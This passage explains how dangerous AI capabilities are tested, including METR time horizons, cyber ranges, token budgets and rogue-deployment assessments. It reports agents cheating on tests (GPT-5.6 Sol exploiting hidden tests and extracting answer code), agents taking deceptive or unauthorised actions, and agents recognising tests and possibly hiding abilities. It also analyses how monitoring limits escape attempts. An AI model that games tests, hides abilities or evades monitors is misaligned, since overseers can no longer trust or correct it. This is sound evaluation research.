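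Releasing an agent to see whether it replicates itself would be irresponsible, so Kinniment and colleagues chose 12 smaller tasks that cover the main abilities a self-replicating agent would need. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), a later paper on the same threat, describes two of them: writing another language-model agent, and writing a script that starts the agent again whenever its machine restarts. According to the survey *Evaluating Large Language Models* (2023), the easiest tasks involved little more than looking up a piece of text, and the hardest included fine-tuning a language model (training it further for a particular purpose). Kinniment and colleagues built four simple agents, which completed only the easiest tasks.

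When a threat is split into tasks, failure is more informative than success. An agent that can't do a necessary task can't carry out the threat, but one that passes all 12 tasks might still be unable to combine them while people try to stop it. The less effort testers put into getting an agent to succeed, the less reassuring its failure is. Kinniment and colleagues expected that fine-tuning could produce much more competent agents, even if the training had nothing to do with replication. They also didn't think their results gave good assurance about the next generation of models unless developers tested those models during training.

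The choice of threat model also affects what developers test. Anthropic's threat model for autonomous replication put more weight on hacking and on deceiving people. Two developers can therefore both report testing for autonomous replication when they have tested rather different things.

Pass-or-fail results don't show how close an agent came to completing a task. In 2024 Phuong and colleagues, whose charity-donation test Narayanan and Kapoor criticised, divided their tasks into milestones that earned partial credit. For example, the milestones for setting up a working copy of a model on a rented server might be renting the server, installing the software, transferring the model and starting it. An agent that fails only at the last step scores three out of four instead of zero. If successive models score one, two and then three, the tester has some warning before the first complete success.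 But milestones can mislead when they differ in difficulty, because the last one may take longer to reach than the other three together. They are also based on a particular route, so an agent that finds a shortcut may miss credit for steps it didn't need.

### Running the test

The test environment has to behave the way the agent expects without putting anyone at risk. Testers often load the files and software for one task onto a virtual computer that they can wipe afterwards.

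METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes testing new models in two stages. METR's staff first try a new model on a small development set of tasks, where they choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. The scaffold may be general-purpose or a commercial product such as Claude Code. Testers call this work elicitation because it aims to draw out a model's best performance. The staff then run the model on a larger, separate test set. If they adjusted the scaffold on the test tasks, part of the score would come from tuning to those tasks.

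The agent makes six independent attempts at each task, within limits on time and the amount of text it can process. The roughly 1,000 runs should take about a day, but the process typically takes at least one to two weeks because the infrastructure breaks or a task needs repair. Software then flags runs in which the agent may have cheated the scoring, and several people read the records of those runs and decide whether to change the score.

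The scaffold measurably affects results. When METR moved from its own testing software, Vivaria, to the AI Security Institute's Inspect, it ran five models on the same tasks under both. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that two of them, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better under Vivaria, apparently because they were sensitive to details of the scaffold and its prompts. The other three showed no significant difference.

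### Human time as the yardstick

A score of 60% means little without knowing how hard the tasks are. METR measures difficulty by how long a task takes a skilled person. It hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agent. They have no prior knowledge of the task's context, so a "two-hour task" is one that would take a new employee or freelancer two hours. Someone who already knew the code might need much less time.

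If several people finish a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times. If two people took two hours and eight hours, the geometric mean is $\sqrt{2 \times 8} = 4$ hours, while the ordinary average is five. The choice matters because times vary so much. According to METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), using ordinary averages would make the estimated task lengths about 25% longer. METR leaves out people who failed, since they often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. Including them, on the assumption that they would have needed more time than they spent, would also lengthen the estimates.

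When nobody has produced a reliable time for a task, a researcher estimates it. Times for long tasks are usually estimated because paying several experts to work on the same problem for two days is expensive. Of the 31 tasks in the current suite that should take eight hours or more, only five have measured times. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) compares estimates with measured times and finds that 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length, so a task listed at eight hours could plausibly take a person two hours.

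### The time horizon

METR summarizes a model's results in one number, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long people take to do it, at which the model has a 50% success rate. It doesn't measure how long the agent runs, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

To find the horizon, METR fits a curve to the results. If $t$ is the time a person needs for a task, $h$ is the agent's 50% horizon and $b$ is the slope of the curve, the chance of success is

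$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-b(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}.$$

This is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When $t$ equals $h$, the exponent is zero and $P$ is one half. Because the logarithms are to base 2, their difference is the number of times the task's length would have to double to reach the horizon. Halving the task's length multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by $e^b$. The larger $b$ is, the more abruptly the agent goes from usually succeeding to usually failing as tasks get longer.

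Two points on the curve are enough to determine it. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 1.5 hours. Going from 12 hours to 1.5 takes three halvings, and over those three halvings the odds rise from 1 to 1 up to 4 to 1. So $3b = \ln 4$, which makes $b$ about 0.46. (METR uses natural logarithms, which gives a slope of $b / \ln 2$, here 0.67.) Turning the formula around gives the length of task at any success rate $p$:

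$$t_p = h \times 2^{-\frac{1}{b}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}}.$$

| Success rate | Odds of success | Length of task |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 to 4 | 96 hours |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 12 hours |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 1.5 hours |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 27 minutes |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | 9 minutes |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 44 seconds |

A business that accepts one failure in 20 could therefore trust an agent with a "12-hour horizon" with nine-minute tasks. METR points out that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more.

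The agent in the table is hypothetical, but its two horizons are realistic. METR measured a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, and the best 80% horizon of any model on 20 April 2026 was 1.5 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The two figures probably belong to different models, because Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was about 1 hour 10 minutes. Using that 80% horizon instead makes the slope shallower and lowers the 95% horizon to about five minutes.

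The top and bottom rows of the table shouldn't be taken literally. No task in METR's suite is longer than 30 hours, so it can't test the claim about 96-hour tasks. At the other end, METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would take around 300 highly varied tasks of each length, almost all free of errors. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect agent would score at most 98%, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero.

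### Fitting the curve

METR chooses the values of $h$ and $b$ that make the model's record of successes and failures most probable. The suite's 228 tasks fall into about 80 families of similar tasks, and METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size. A family of sixteen near-identical tasks therefore counts as four, so a model can't get a long horizon just by being good at one kind of puzzle.

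METR estimates the uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means repeating the calculation many times on random selections of task families, tasks and attempts. For Claude Opus 4.5, the central estimate was 5 hours 20 minutes, and bootstrapping gave a 95% confidence interval from under three hours to about twelve.

A curve with only two parameters can produce strange results. METR tried replacing all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with successes. This hypothetical model is strictly better than the real one, but its 50% horizon came out lower, at nine hours instead of twelve. Capable models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and the curve has to slope gently to fit those failures. The gentle slope makes it cross 50% at a longer task length, where there are few tasks to constrain it. Without the failures, the curve is steeper and crosses 50% sooner, while the 80% horizon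 almost doubles to over two hours. METR also found that using one slope for all models predicted results on unseen families of tasks better than fitting a separate slope for each, which suggests that part of the difference between models' slopes is noise.

The ranking of real models can depend on the success rate used. METR's announcement *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*, which uses an older version of the suite, gives Opus 4.5 an 80% horizon of 27 minutes and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max one of 32. At 50% the order reverses, with 289 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 173 for Codex-Max. The success curves implied by these figures cross at tasks of about 50 minutes. Codex-Max was the more reliable choice for shorter tasks, and Opus 4.5 the more worrying model for anyone concerned about long ones. The wide confidence intervals make the exact crossing point uncertain, but the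 50% horizon alone would not have shown that the ranking changes with task length.

### How fast the horizon has grown

When METR enlarged its suite in January 2026, it measured several older models again.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
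| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |

In March METR corrected a fitting mistake that had made the curves too shallow. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, includes the correction, so the jump from Opus 4.5 is somewhat larger than a comparison with this table suggests. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

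The horizon's doubling time depends on the start date. It is 196 days measured from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. At those rates, the horizon grows by a factor of about 3.6, 7 and 17 a year respectively, so a planner who used the wrong rate would have a badly wrong forecast within two years. The recent acceleration is probably real. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 40% acceleration in METR's series to October 2024, and finds a larger one that year in Epoch's own index, which combines many benchmarks. It notes that both roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering.

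Some of the difference comes from the choice of tasks, though. On the old suite, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made growth look faster even though the models were the same. METR is confident in the overall trend because a horizon that has grown from seconds to hours must have grown quickly, even if each measurement is off by a factor of two.

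The series also covers only software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, in tasks with clear goals and automatic scoring. Horizons in mathematics are similar, but METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which an agent operates a computer by looking at the screen. METR estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. An agent with a given headline figure might therefore be dangerous on a corporate network but close to harmless in a laboratory.

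### Cyber ranges

Many cybersecurity tests are capture-the-flag exercises, puzzles in which the agent must exploit a weakness in one program to find a hidden string of text. They test whether an agent has a particular skill. A real intruder has to combine many skills, for example by using a password from one machine to reach another that holds something more valuable.

A cyber range tests skills in combination. The AI Security Institute's range The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from first exploring it to taking it over completely. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish the attack. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to do so, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

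If the 32 steps were independent and equally hard, an agent would need a success rate of $0.3^{1/32}$, or about 96%, on each step to finish all of them 30% of the time. The institute also counts how many steps an agent completes. Like Phuong and colleagues' milestones, this count can show that a model gets further than its predecessor even if it never finishes.

### How high a success rate is dangerous

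Whether 30% is a lot depends on what happens after a failure. If an attacker can simply try again, with the same chance each time, five tries succeed at least once with probability

$$1 - (1 - 0.3)^5 \approx 0.83.$$

Testers call this measure pass@5, or pass@k for $k$ attempts. The chance of five successes in a row, which matters more to an honest business, is 0.2%.

Ten attempts are also too few for a precise estimate, since three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The chance of at least one success in five tries would be 29% at the low end of that range and more than 99% at the high end.

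The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, and they often aren't. METR looked at how GPT-5 did on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its horizon. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, its average across all the tasks is 50%. With five tries at each task, it would succeed at least once on about two-thirds of them, because retrying doesn't help with the third it always fails. Applying the formula to the 50% average would give 97%. The danger from repeated attempts therefore depends on the success rate on the particular target, and an average over many different tasks can exaggerate it.

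Other threats allow few retries. An agent that tries to copy itself out of its developer's servers may set off an alarm. Suppose it succeeds with probability $p$ on each try, each failure has a chance $c$ of getting it caught and shut down, and otherwise it tries again. Its chance of eventually succeeding is

$$\frac{p}{p + c(1-p)}.$$

With $p$ at 30%, this is 81% if the guards catch one failure in ten, 46% if they catch half, and 30% if they catch every one. Good monitoring can cut the risk by more than half without making the agent any less capable, so a tester can't name a dangerous success rate without assuming something about the defences. A 50% or even a 20% horizon may be the right measure for a criminal probing thousands of poorly defended firms, while sabotage that must go unnoticed at every step requires one close to 95% or higher.

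### AI research and self-copying

Tests of research ability address a different worry, that AI systems could speed up the development of more capable ones. Shevlane and colleagues listed this as a dangerous capability, whether a model builds new AI systems itself or makes human developers of risky technology much more productive.

METR's RE-Bench (2024) gives agents and human experts the same open-ended machine-learning problems, such as making a program run faster or repairing a damaged model. The best agents at the time scored higher than the experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored slightly higher with eight because they made better use of the extra time.

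METR's current suite includes five RE-Bench tasks, which METR scores as pass or fail. Claude Opus 4.5 always passed one of them, and passed the other four on 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% of its attempts. A few months later, Opus 4.6 passed those four on 100%, 100%, 86% and 100% of its attempts.

These five tasks, all public, have a large effect on the time horizon. When METR removed every public task from the suite, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, while other models' horizons mostly moved by 5 to 10%. METR thinks the likelier explanation is that Opus 4.6 is particularly good at improving a measurable score, as it also was on similar tasks in Anthropic's own tests, rather than that it had seen the solutions. Anthropic said it hadn't trained the model on the tasks, and METR found no sign of memorisation in simple checks. Research includes a good deal of this kind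 of work, but researchers also have to choose the question and judge whether the answer matters, both of which are already decided in RE-Bench.

Tests of self-copying have progressed since Kinniment and colleagues' 12 tasks. The 2025 paper on self-replication reports that AI systems have copied themselves without human help, which is one of the steps that worried METR. An agent that copies its files to a machine it already controls hasn't had to pay for the machine, keep the copy running or avoid people who want to switch it off. A test that starts the agent on a machine with the model's files and spare computing power removes much of the difficulty. Copying matters most in combination with the hacking skills that cyber ranges measure, because an agent that can break into other computers doesn't need to rent them.

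### What a joint exercise taught about method

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), published in January 2026, describes an exercise by an international network of government testing bodies that mainly examined the tests themselves. Participants came from eight countries and the European Commission. One group, led by Singapore, tested whether agents would commit fraud or leak private information. The other, led by the UK, tested hacking skills. The models were weak by the standards of late 2026, so the lessons about method are still more useful than the scores.

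The fraud and privacy tests mainly assessed propensity. Two models, working as agents, attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages with simulated tools. Some tasks were plainly criminal, while others were innocent but contained a hidden malicious instruction or an easily missed risk, such as a password in a file of posts to publish. Refusal counted as a pass on a criminal task but as a failure on an innocent one. The French team concluded that a single pass rate for all the tasks was extremely difficult to interpret, and recommended a separate rate for each kind of situation.

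Weak skills can also look like good behaviour. The Canadian team found that agents resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English. After reading the trajectories, the team concluded that the agents were simply worse at carrying out the instructions in Farsi. It expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved.

Because marking by hand is slow, language models marked the trajectories alongside human annotators. One model's marks differed from the humans' on 15 to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other's on 23 to 41%. Both models tended to be more lenient. In one case, a user asked an agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and the models classed the request as harmless. In others, the agent began a criminal task and stopped to ask a question. Humans failed the agent for having started, but some of the models passed it because it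 hadn't finished. With error rates this high, automatic marking can help people find the trajectories worth reading but can't replace human review.

Seah and colleagues also found that unrealistic tools spoiled some results. A simulated search tool for GitHub, a site where programmers share code, didn't accept search terms that the real one does. Agents kept using those terms and failed. Unrealistic tools also give an agent more reason to suspect it is being tested, and several agents said they were in a simulation before carrying out a harmful task.

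To measure hacking ability, the testers gave two open-weight models, called Model E and Model F, two sets of capture-the-flag exercises and changed one setting at a time. The choice of exercises mattered most. Model E succeeded in about 68% of attempts on the easier set, InterCode, and 11% on the harder one, Cybench, so a hacking score means little unless the test is named. Changing the prompt or removing a single tool made no significant difference, and neither did a larger text budget, though Seah and colleagues warn that this may not hold for more capable models.

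When the agents had no tool for running system commands, they ran them from inside a Python program. The testers wanted to see how robust the agents were, but the result also matters to anyone who limits an agent's tools as a safeguard, because removing a tool does little if another can do the same job.

Repeating each task reduced the uncertainty in the success rate over the first five attempts, but further attempts reduced it little. Model F succeeded on some attempts and failed on others in 45 of the 79 InterCode tasks, and Model E did so in 39. With only one attempt per task, many of these would have been recorded as tasks the model could not do, so Seah and colleagues suggest that future exercises consider pass@k.

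The best setting for one model wasn't the best for the other. Model E did worse when the testers raised its temperature, which makes a model's output more random, while Model F was hardly affected. (The exercise's list of key findings swaps the two models.) Seah and colleagues recommend trying such settings on a few tasks before the main test.

Trajectories showed differences between failures that looked the same in the scores. Model F explicitly gave up in about 40% of its failed runs, often long before it ran out of budget. Model E rarely gave up, but in more than half of all its runs it restated almost the same plan from one step to the next. Telling Model F to keep going might improve its results, but Model E would probably use extra time to repeat itself.

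Some of the failures came from errors in the test setup. A search for error messages found signs of a fault in the environment in 13% of Model E's failed attempts on InterCode and 40% of Model F's. Most of these tasks could still be solved another way, so the faults don't account for every failure. But both models failed one task in all ten attempts after the virtual machine couldn't download a file that any web browser could open. In another task, the instructions referred to "encrypt.txt", but the file was actually called "encrypt.py", and that mistake alone caused four of ten attempts to fail.

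## Whether the tests give accurate and timely warning

A misnamed file can make an agent look weaker than it is, and so can stopping the agent too early. Testers cap how much text an agent may process in one run because processing text costs money. They measure the text in tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes. An agent that reaches the cap without an answer fails the task, even if it was one step from finishing.

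### Scores that are too low

The AI Security Institute had warned in an earlier cyber study that small token budgets lead testers to underestimate time horizons. Its later paper, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), measured how much these budgets matter across seven benchmarks. The researchers ran six models on five tests of software engineering, mathematics, medicine and academic knowledge, and added results from two of the institute's own cyber tests. The limit per attempt was between 5 and 30 million tokens, and up to 100 million in the cyber tests. When a run grew long, the scaffold summarised its earlier part. In the five non-cyber tests, a model could submit up to 999 answers.

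AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the token budget from one million to ten million improved performance on software tasks by about 25%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the gain was about 22% with up to five million tokens. Agents solved about 8% of the cyber tasks only with ten million tokens or more. On HealthBench, a medical test, extra tokens made almost no difference. AISI thinks extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code.

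Many evaluators already allow far more than a million tokens on software tasks, so not every published software score is 25% too low. McFadyen and colleagues found that going beyond the largest budgets in common use added only 1.3 percentage points on TerminalBench and 0.3 on SWE-Bench Pro, both software benchmarks. Evaluators usually allow much less on Humanity's Last Exam and on FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, and the gain on each was about 12 points. The gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. A reader who doesn't know the budget can't tell how far a score understates the agent's ability.

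The scoring was also generous. An agent passed if any of its answers was correct, and in half the non-cyber runs the researchers told it after each answer whether it was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 25 points with this feedback and 9 without it. A criminal's agent often gets such feedback because an exploit either works or doesn't, but a scientist's agent working on an open question rarely does. The generous score is therefore a better guide to the danger from hacking than to an agent's usefulness in research.

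### Why a cap cuts off the longest tasks

AISI also compared the tokens that agents used with the time people need, for 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own cyber tasks. If $t$ is the human time and $N$ the number of tokens an agent needs, the relationship is roughly a power law:

$$N = k\,t^{a},$$

where $k$ is a constant and $a$ is between about 0.7 and 1.0. With a budget of $B$ tokens, the longest task an agent can finish is then

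$$t_{\max} = \left(\frac{B}{k}\right)^{1/a}.$$

Ten times the budget lets the agent finish tasks ten times as long if $a$ is 1, and about 27 times as long if $a$ is 0.7. Any task longer than $t_{\max}$ counts as a failure however skilled the agent is, while shorter tasks get a full attempt. No model that AISI tested could finish The Last Ones, the simulated attack that takes an expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

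Individual tasks vary a lot around this trend. AISI also gives round figures of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. By the formula, an hour-long task should need at most 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, but these figures rise faster than that. They are safe to use only as rough orders of magnitude.

Skill also matters. When AISI raised the budget for its cyber tasks from 2.5 to 50 million tokens, the formula implies that $t_{\max}$ rose at least twentyfold, but the 80% time horizon of the best models rose only sevenfold, from about two hours to 14. For many of the longer tasks, the agents apparently had enough tokens but lacked the ability.

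Newer models gain more from a large token budget, so a low cap can hide how much models have improved as well as what they can do. This may be why the joint exercise by government testing bodies, which used weaker models, found no significant benefit from a larger budget. On AISI's shorter cyber tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, so even that cap was too low to show their limits.

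Some users can afford very large budgets. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reports that in October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. McFadyen and colleagues point out that tests with high budgets show what well-funded groups could do, while tests with low budgets show what becomes possible for everyone else. A government worried about foreign intelligence services therefore needs much more expensive tests than one worried about petty thieves.

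### Scores that are too high

Tests can also make agents look more capable than they are, because the tests leave out much of what makes real work difficult. Benchmark tasks usually have a clear goal and an answer that software can check, and most cyber ranges have no defenders. METR found in early 2026 that agents could complete some software projects that would take experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to verify. They did much worse when the work required strategic judgement, stealth or an understanding of an opponent, all of which a spy needs to get past an alert security team. Success on an undefended range therefore probably overstates the danger to a well-guarded bank, but it may be a fair guide to the risk at a small firm with nobody watching its network.

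An agent can also get a high score without doing the task. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same type of scaffold. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden exploits that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer.

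METR's estimate depends heavily on how it treats these runs:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | – |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. At the 89-day doubling time METR measured for 2024 and 2025, that gap equals more than a year of progress. Leaving out the cheating runs doesn't solve the problem, because it removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate.

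Counting cheating as failure makes sense for an employer who wants to know whether Sol can do a week of honest engineering, though Sol might have solved some of the tasks without cheating if it had tried. A security team has reason to count at least some of the cheating as success, since finding and exploiting a flaw in the test software is a hacking skill.

METR considered none of the three figures robust. It concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models, based partly on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend. The judgement was sensible, but the time horizon itself contributed little to it. Relying on the trend is also least safe when a model is much better than the trend predicts, which is when a warning would be most valuable.

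### Benchmarks and OpenAI's own research

OpenAI's November report shows how well agents do real tasks that its researchers give them. Between March and October 2026, their estimated success rate without human help rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring model training, but only 35% at launching it and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also gives rates of 69% for communication tasks and 43% for building research infrastructure.

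Using the middle of each time range, METR's horizon formula gives a rough comparison with its benchmark:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | About 50 minutes | About 2 hours 15 minutes |
| 80% horizon | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

The 80% figures are less certain than the 50% figures because they lie far outside the two-to-eight-hour range of the data. Still, the October 50% horizon is only about a fifth of METR's lowest figure for Sol, even though OpenAI had a newer model by then. The 50% horizon also grew quickly while the 80% horizon barely changed, which means agents became much more likely to succeed at long tasks but not much more reliable on short ones.

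Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, also concludes that the well-known charts badly exaggerate what agents can do in practice. He puts the 80% horizon at 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting its success rates upward to allow for unclear requests and faulty tools, and at nine minutes for Google. He calculates that extrapolating from benchmarks gives horizons 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

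Part of the gap probably exists because METR times people who are new to the code. Naam notes that an expert in the field might finish up to ten times faster, so a task that METR lists as ten hours might count as one hour at OpenAI.

OpenAI's data also have weaknesses. Researchers choose which tasks to give agents, and Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports the company's warning that changes in those choices may explain part of the improvement. For its earlier September post, *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI used an AI system to judge whether agents had succeeded and left out uncertain cases. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in that post needed at least one human intervention.

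OpenAI's figures are a better guide than METR's benchmark to how soon agents could take over AI research. They are less useful for estimating the danger from criminals, who can choose easy targets and try again after a failure.

### Running out of hard tasks

A test is saturated when the best systems score too high for it to measure how much they improve on earlier ones. METR's suite approached this point in the spring of 2026. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks were that long, so changing the result on one of them moves the success rate in that range by 20 percentage points. METR said the suite could still distinguish a much more capable model from the best known ones, but couldn't measure the difference precisely.

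AISI's hardest cyber range, Zero Energy, was saturated in the first round of testing that used it, because two models solved it and the result couldn't show which was better.

Saturation also removes the simplest evidence that a model is safe, which is that it fails at tasks a dangerous project would require. Once the model passes all the tests, the developer has to write harder ones or rely on another argument, such as the strength of the safeguards.

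METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added harder tasks that were much longer and more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. These tasks leave models plenty of room to improve, but people have to judge at least some of the answers, which slows testing and introduces disagreements over marking.

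### Agents that recognise a test

Christiano's cautious developer went wrong by assuming that an agent couldn't recognise a test. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol was substantially aware of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. An agent that recognises a test might behave better than it would in real use. It might also perform worse on purpose if it had a reason to hide an ability, which would make its capability score too low.

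An agent's awareness that it is being tested matters less when it passes a capability test. If an agent takes over a simulated network, it has shown that it can do so on that network, whatever it believed about the setting. Good behaviour is harder to interpret because it may depend on whether the agent believes the setting is real.

METR was somewhat reassured that Sol's misbehaviour was easy to see. Because OpenAI had detected and reported it, METR thought the company would probably also detect something worse. If future models showed much less misbehaviour, METR might become more worried, because the models could have learned to avoid detection. METR says a conventional test before release can't settle whether such a model is safer or just better at hiding its misbehaviour, because evaluators need deep access to a company's internal systems.

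Tests intended for models that work for shorter periods may also miss unwanted actions by models that work alone for long periods. OpenAI drew this lesson from an internal model it designed for such work, and concluded that no fixed set of tests can predict behaviour in every case. It therefore wants to combine tests with gradual access, close monitoring and the ability to suspend a model.

### What "in advance" means

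OpenAI's staff were using that model before the public could, so a test just before release would have come too late to protect the company. Evaluators need access to unreleased models to give an earlier warning.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was an attempt to do this. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. They also shared non-public information about how their staff used agents. METR wrote a private report for each company and, after the companies decided which confidential details it could publish, released a joint report in May.

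METR asked whether agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. Its evidence included six benchmarks, reports of past incidents and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but couldn't hide a large one from an active investigation or keep one running if the company made a serious effort to shut it down.

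METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or unauthorised actions to finish them or to appear to have finished them. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

People who want to understand agents first are looking for early warnings, such as learning that a small rogue deployment was plausible before a robust one became possible. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. But the report appeared about two months after the assessment ended, and at the 89-day doubling rate, time horizons would have grown by about 65% in that time.

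The process also depended on the companies' goodwill. Any of them could have withdrawn without the public finding out. They could remove confidential details, and METR mentioned a removal only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to the assessment. It stands by its conclusions, and it didn't need the companies' approval to publish the joint report. It did need OpenAI's approval to publish its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, although it says OpenAI's review didn't change its conclusions.

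Also in May, METR published a review of part of Anthropic's risk report from February. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. It relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the report.

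METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion anyway, because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own evaluations and the lack of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field. The conclusion was probably right, but some of the best evidence for it became available only because the model was already in use and nothing terrible had happened. If the model had been dangerous, this evidence would have come from the damage it caused.

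METR also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it. By November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at nearly twice the earlier pace, probably mostly because of AI (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026).

### How past forecasts have fared

Few forecasters expected a speed-up that large. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. METR's estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 1.3 to 3, so its low end matches the top of Greenblatt's forecast.

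METR's reassurances haven't lasted long either. In late 2025, METR put the 50% horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, which was on trend, and judged the model a low-risk, incremental improvement. It had also found that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to lead to risks from rogue replication. By March 2026, it considered small rogue deployments plausible inside AI companies. The two findings are compatible because an agent already running inside a company has a much easier start than one that must support itself outside. But a company that relied on the earlier finding would have needed a new assessment within months.

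Forecasters have also expected too much. In AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, agents can by late 2026 complete software tasks that take people months. Naam calculates that these tasks are more than 100 times as long as the real tasks agents can do. But Mowshowitz says METR's findings at Anthropic put progress several months ahead of the scenario. Both can be right, because Naam looks at how long a task an agent can complete alone, and Mowshowitz looks at how much AI speeds up a company's research. Agents that often need help can still speed up research considerably.

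In cybersecurity, estimates of how long task length takes to double have fallen quickly. In December 2025, the British government estimated that it was doubling every eight months. AISI later estimated 4.7 months, using a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task, and newer models then exceeded that trend. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives doubling times for recent models of 67 to 91 days at the same budget and 40 to 50 days at 50 million tokens. Both ranges cover only about a year of releases, so they may not hold for long.

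Suppose that the best agents can complete two-hour cyber tasks today, and that a hospital's defences will fail once agents can complete 16-hour ones. Three doublings separate the two, and the time they take depends on the estimate:

| Estimate | Doubling time | Time until 16-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
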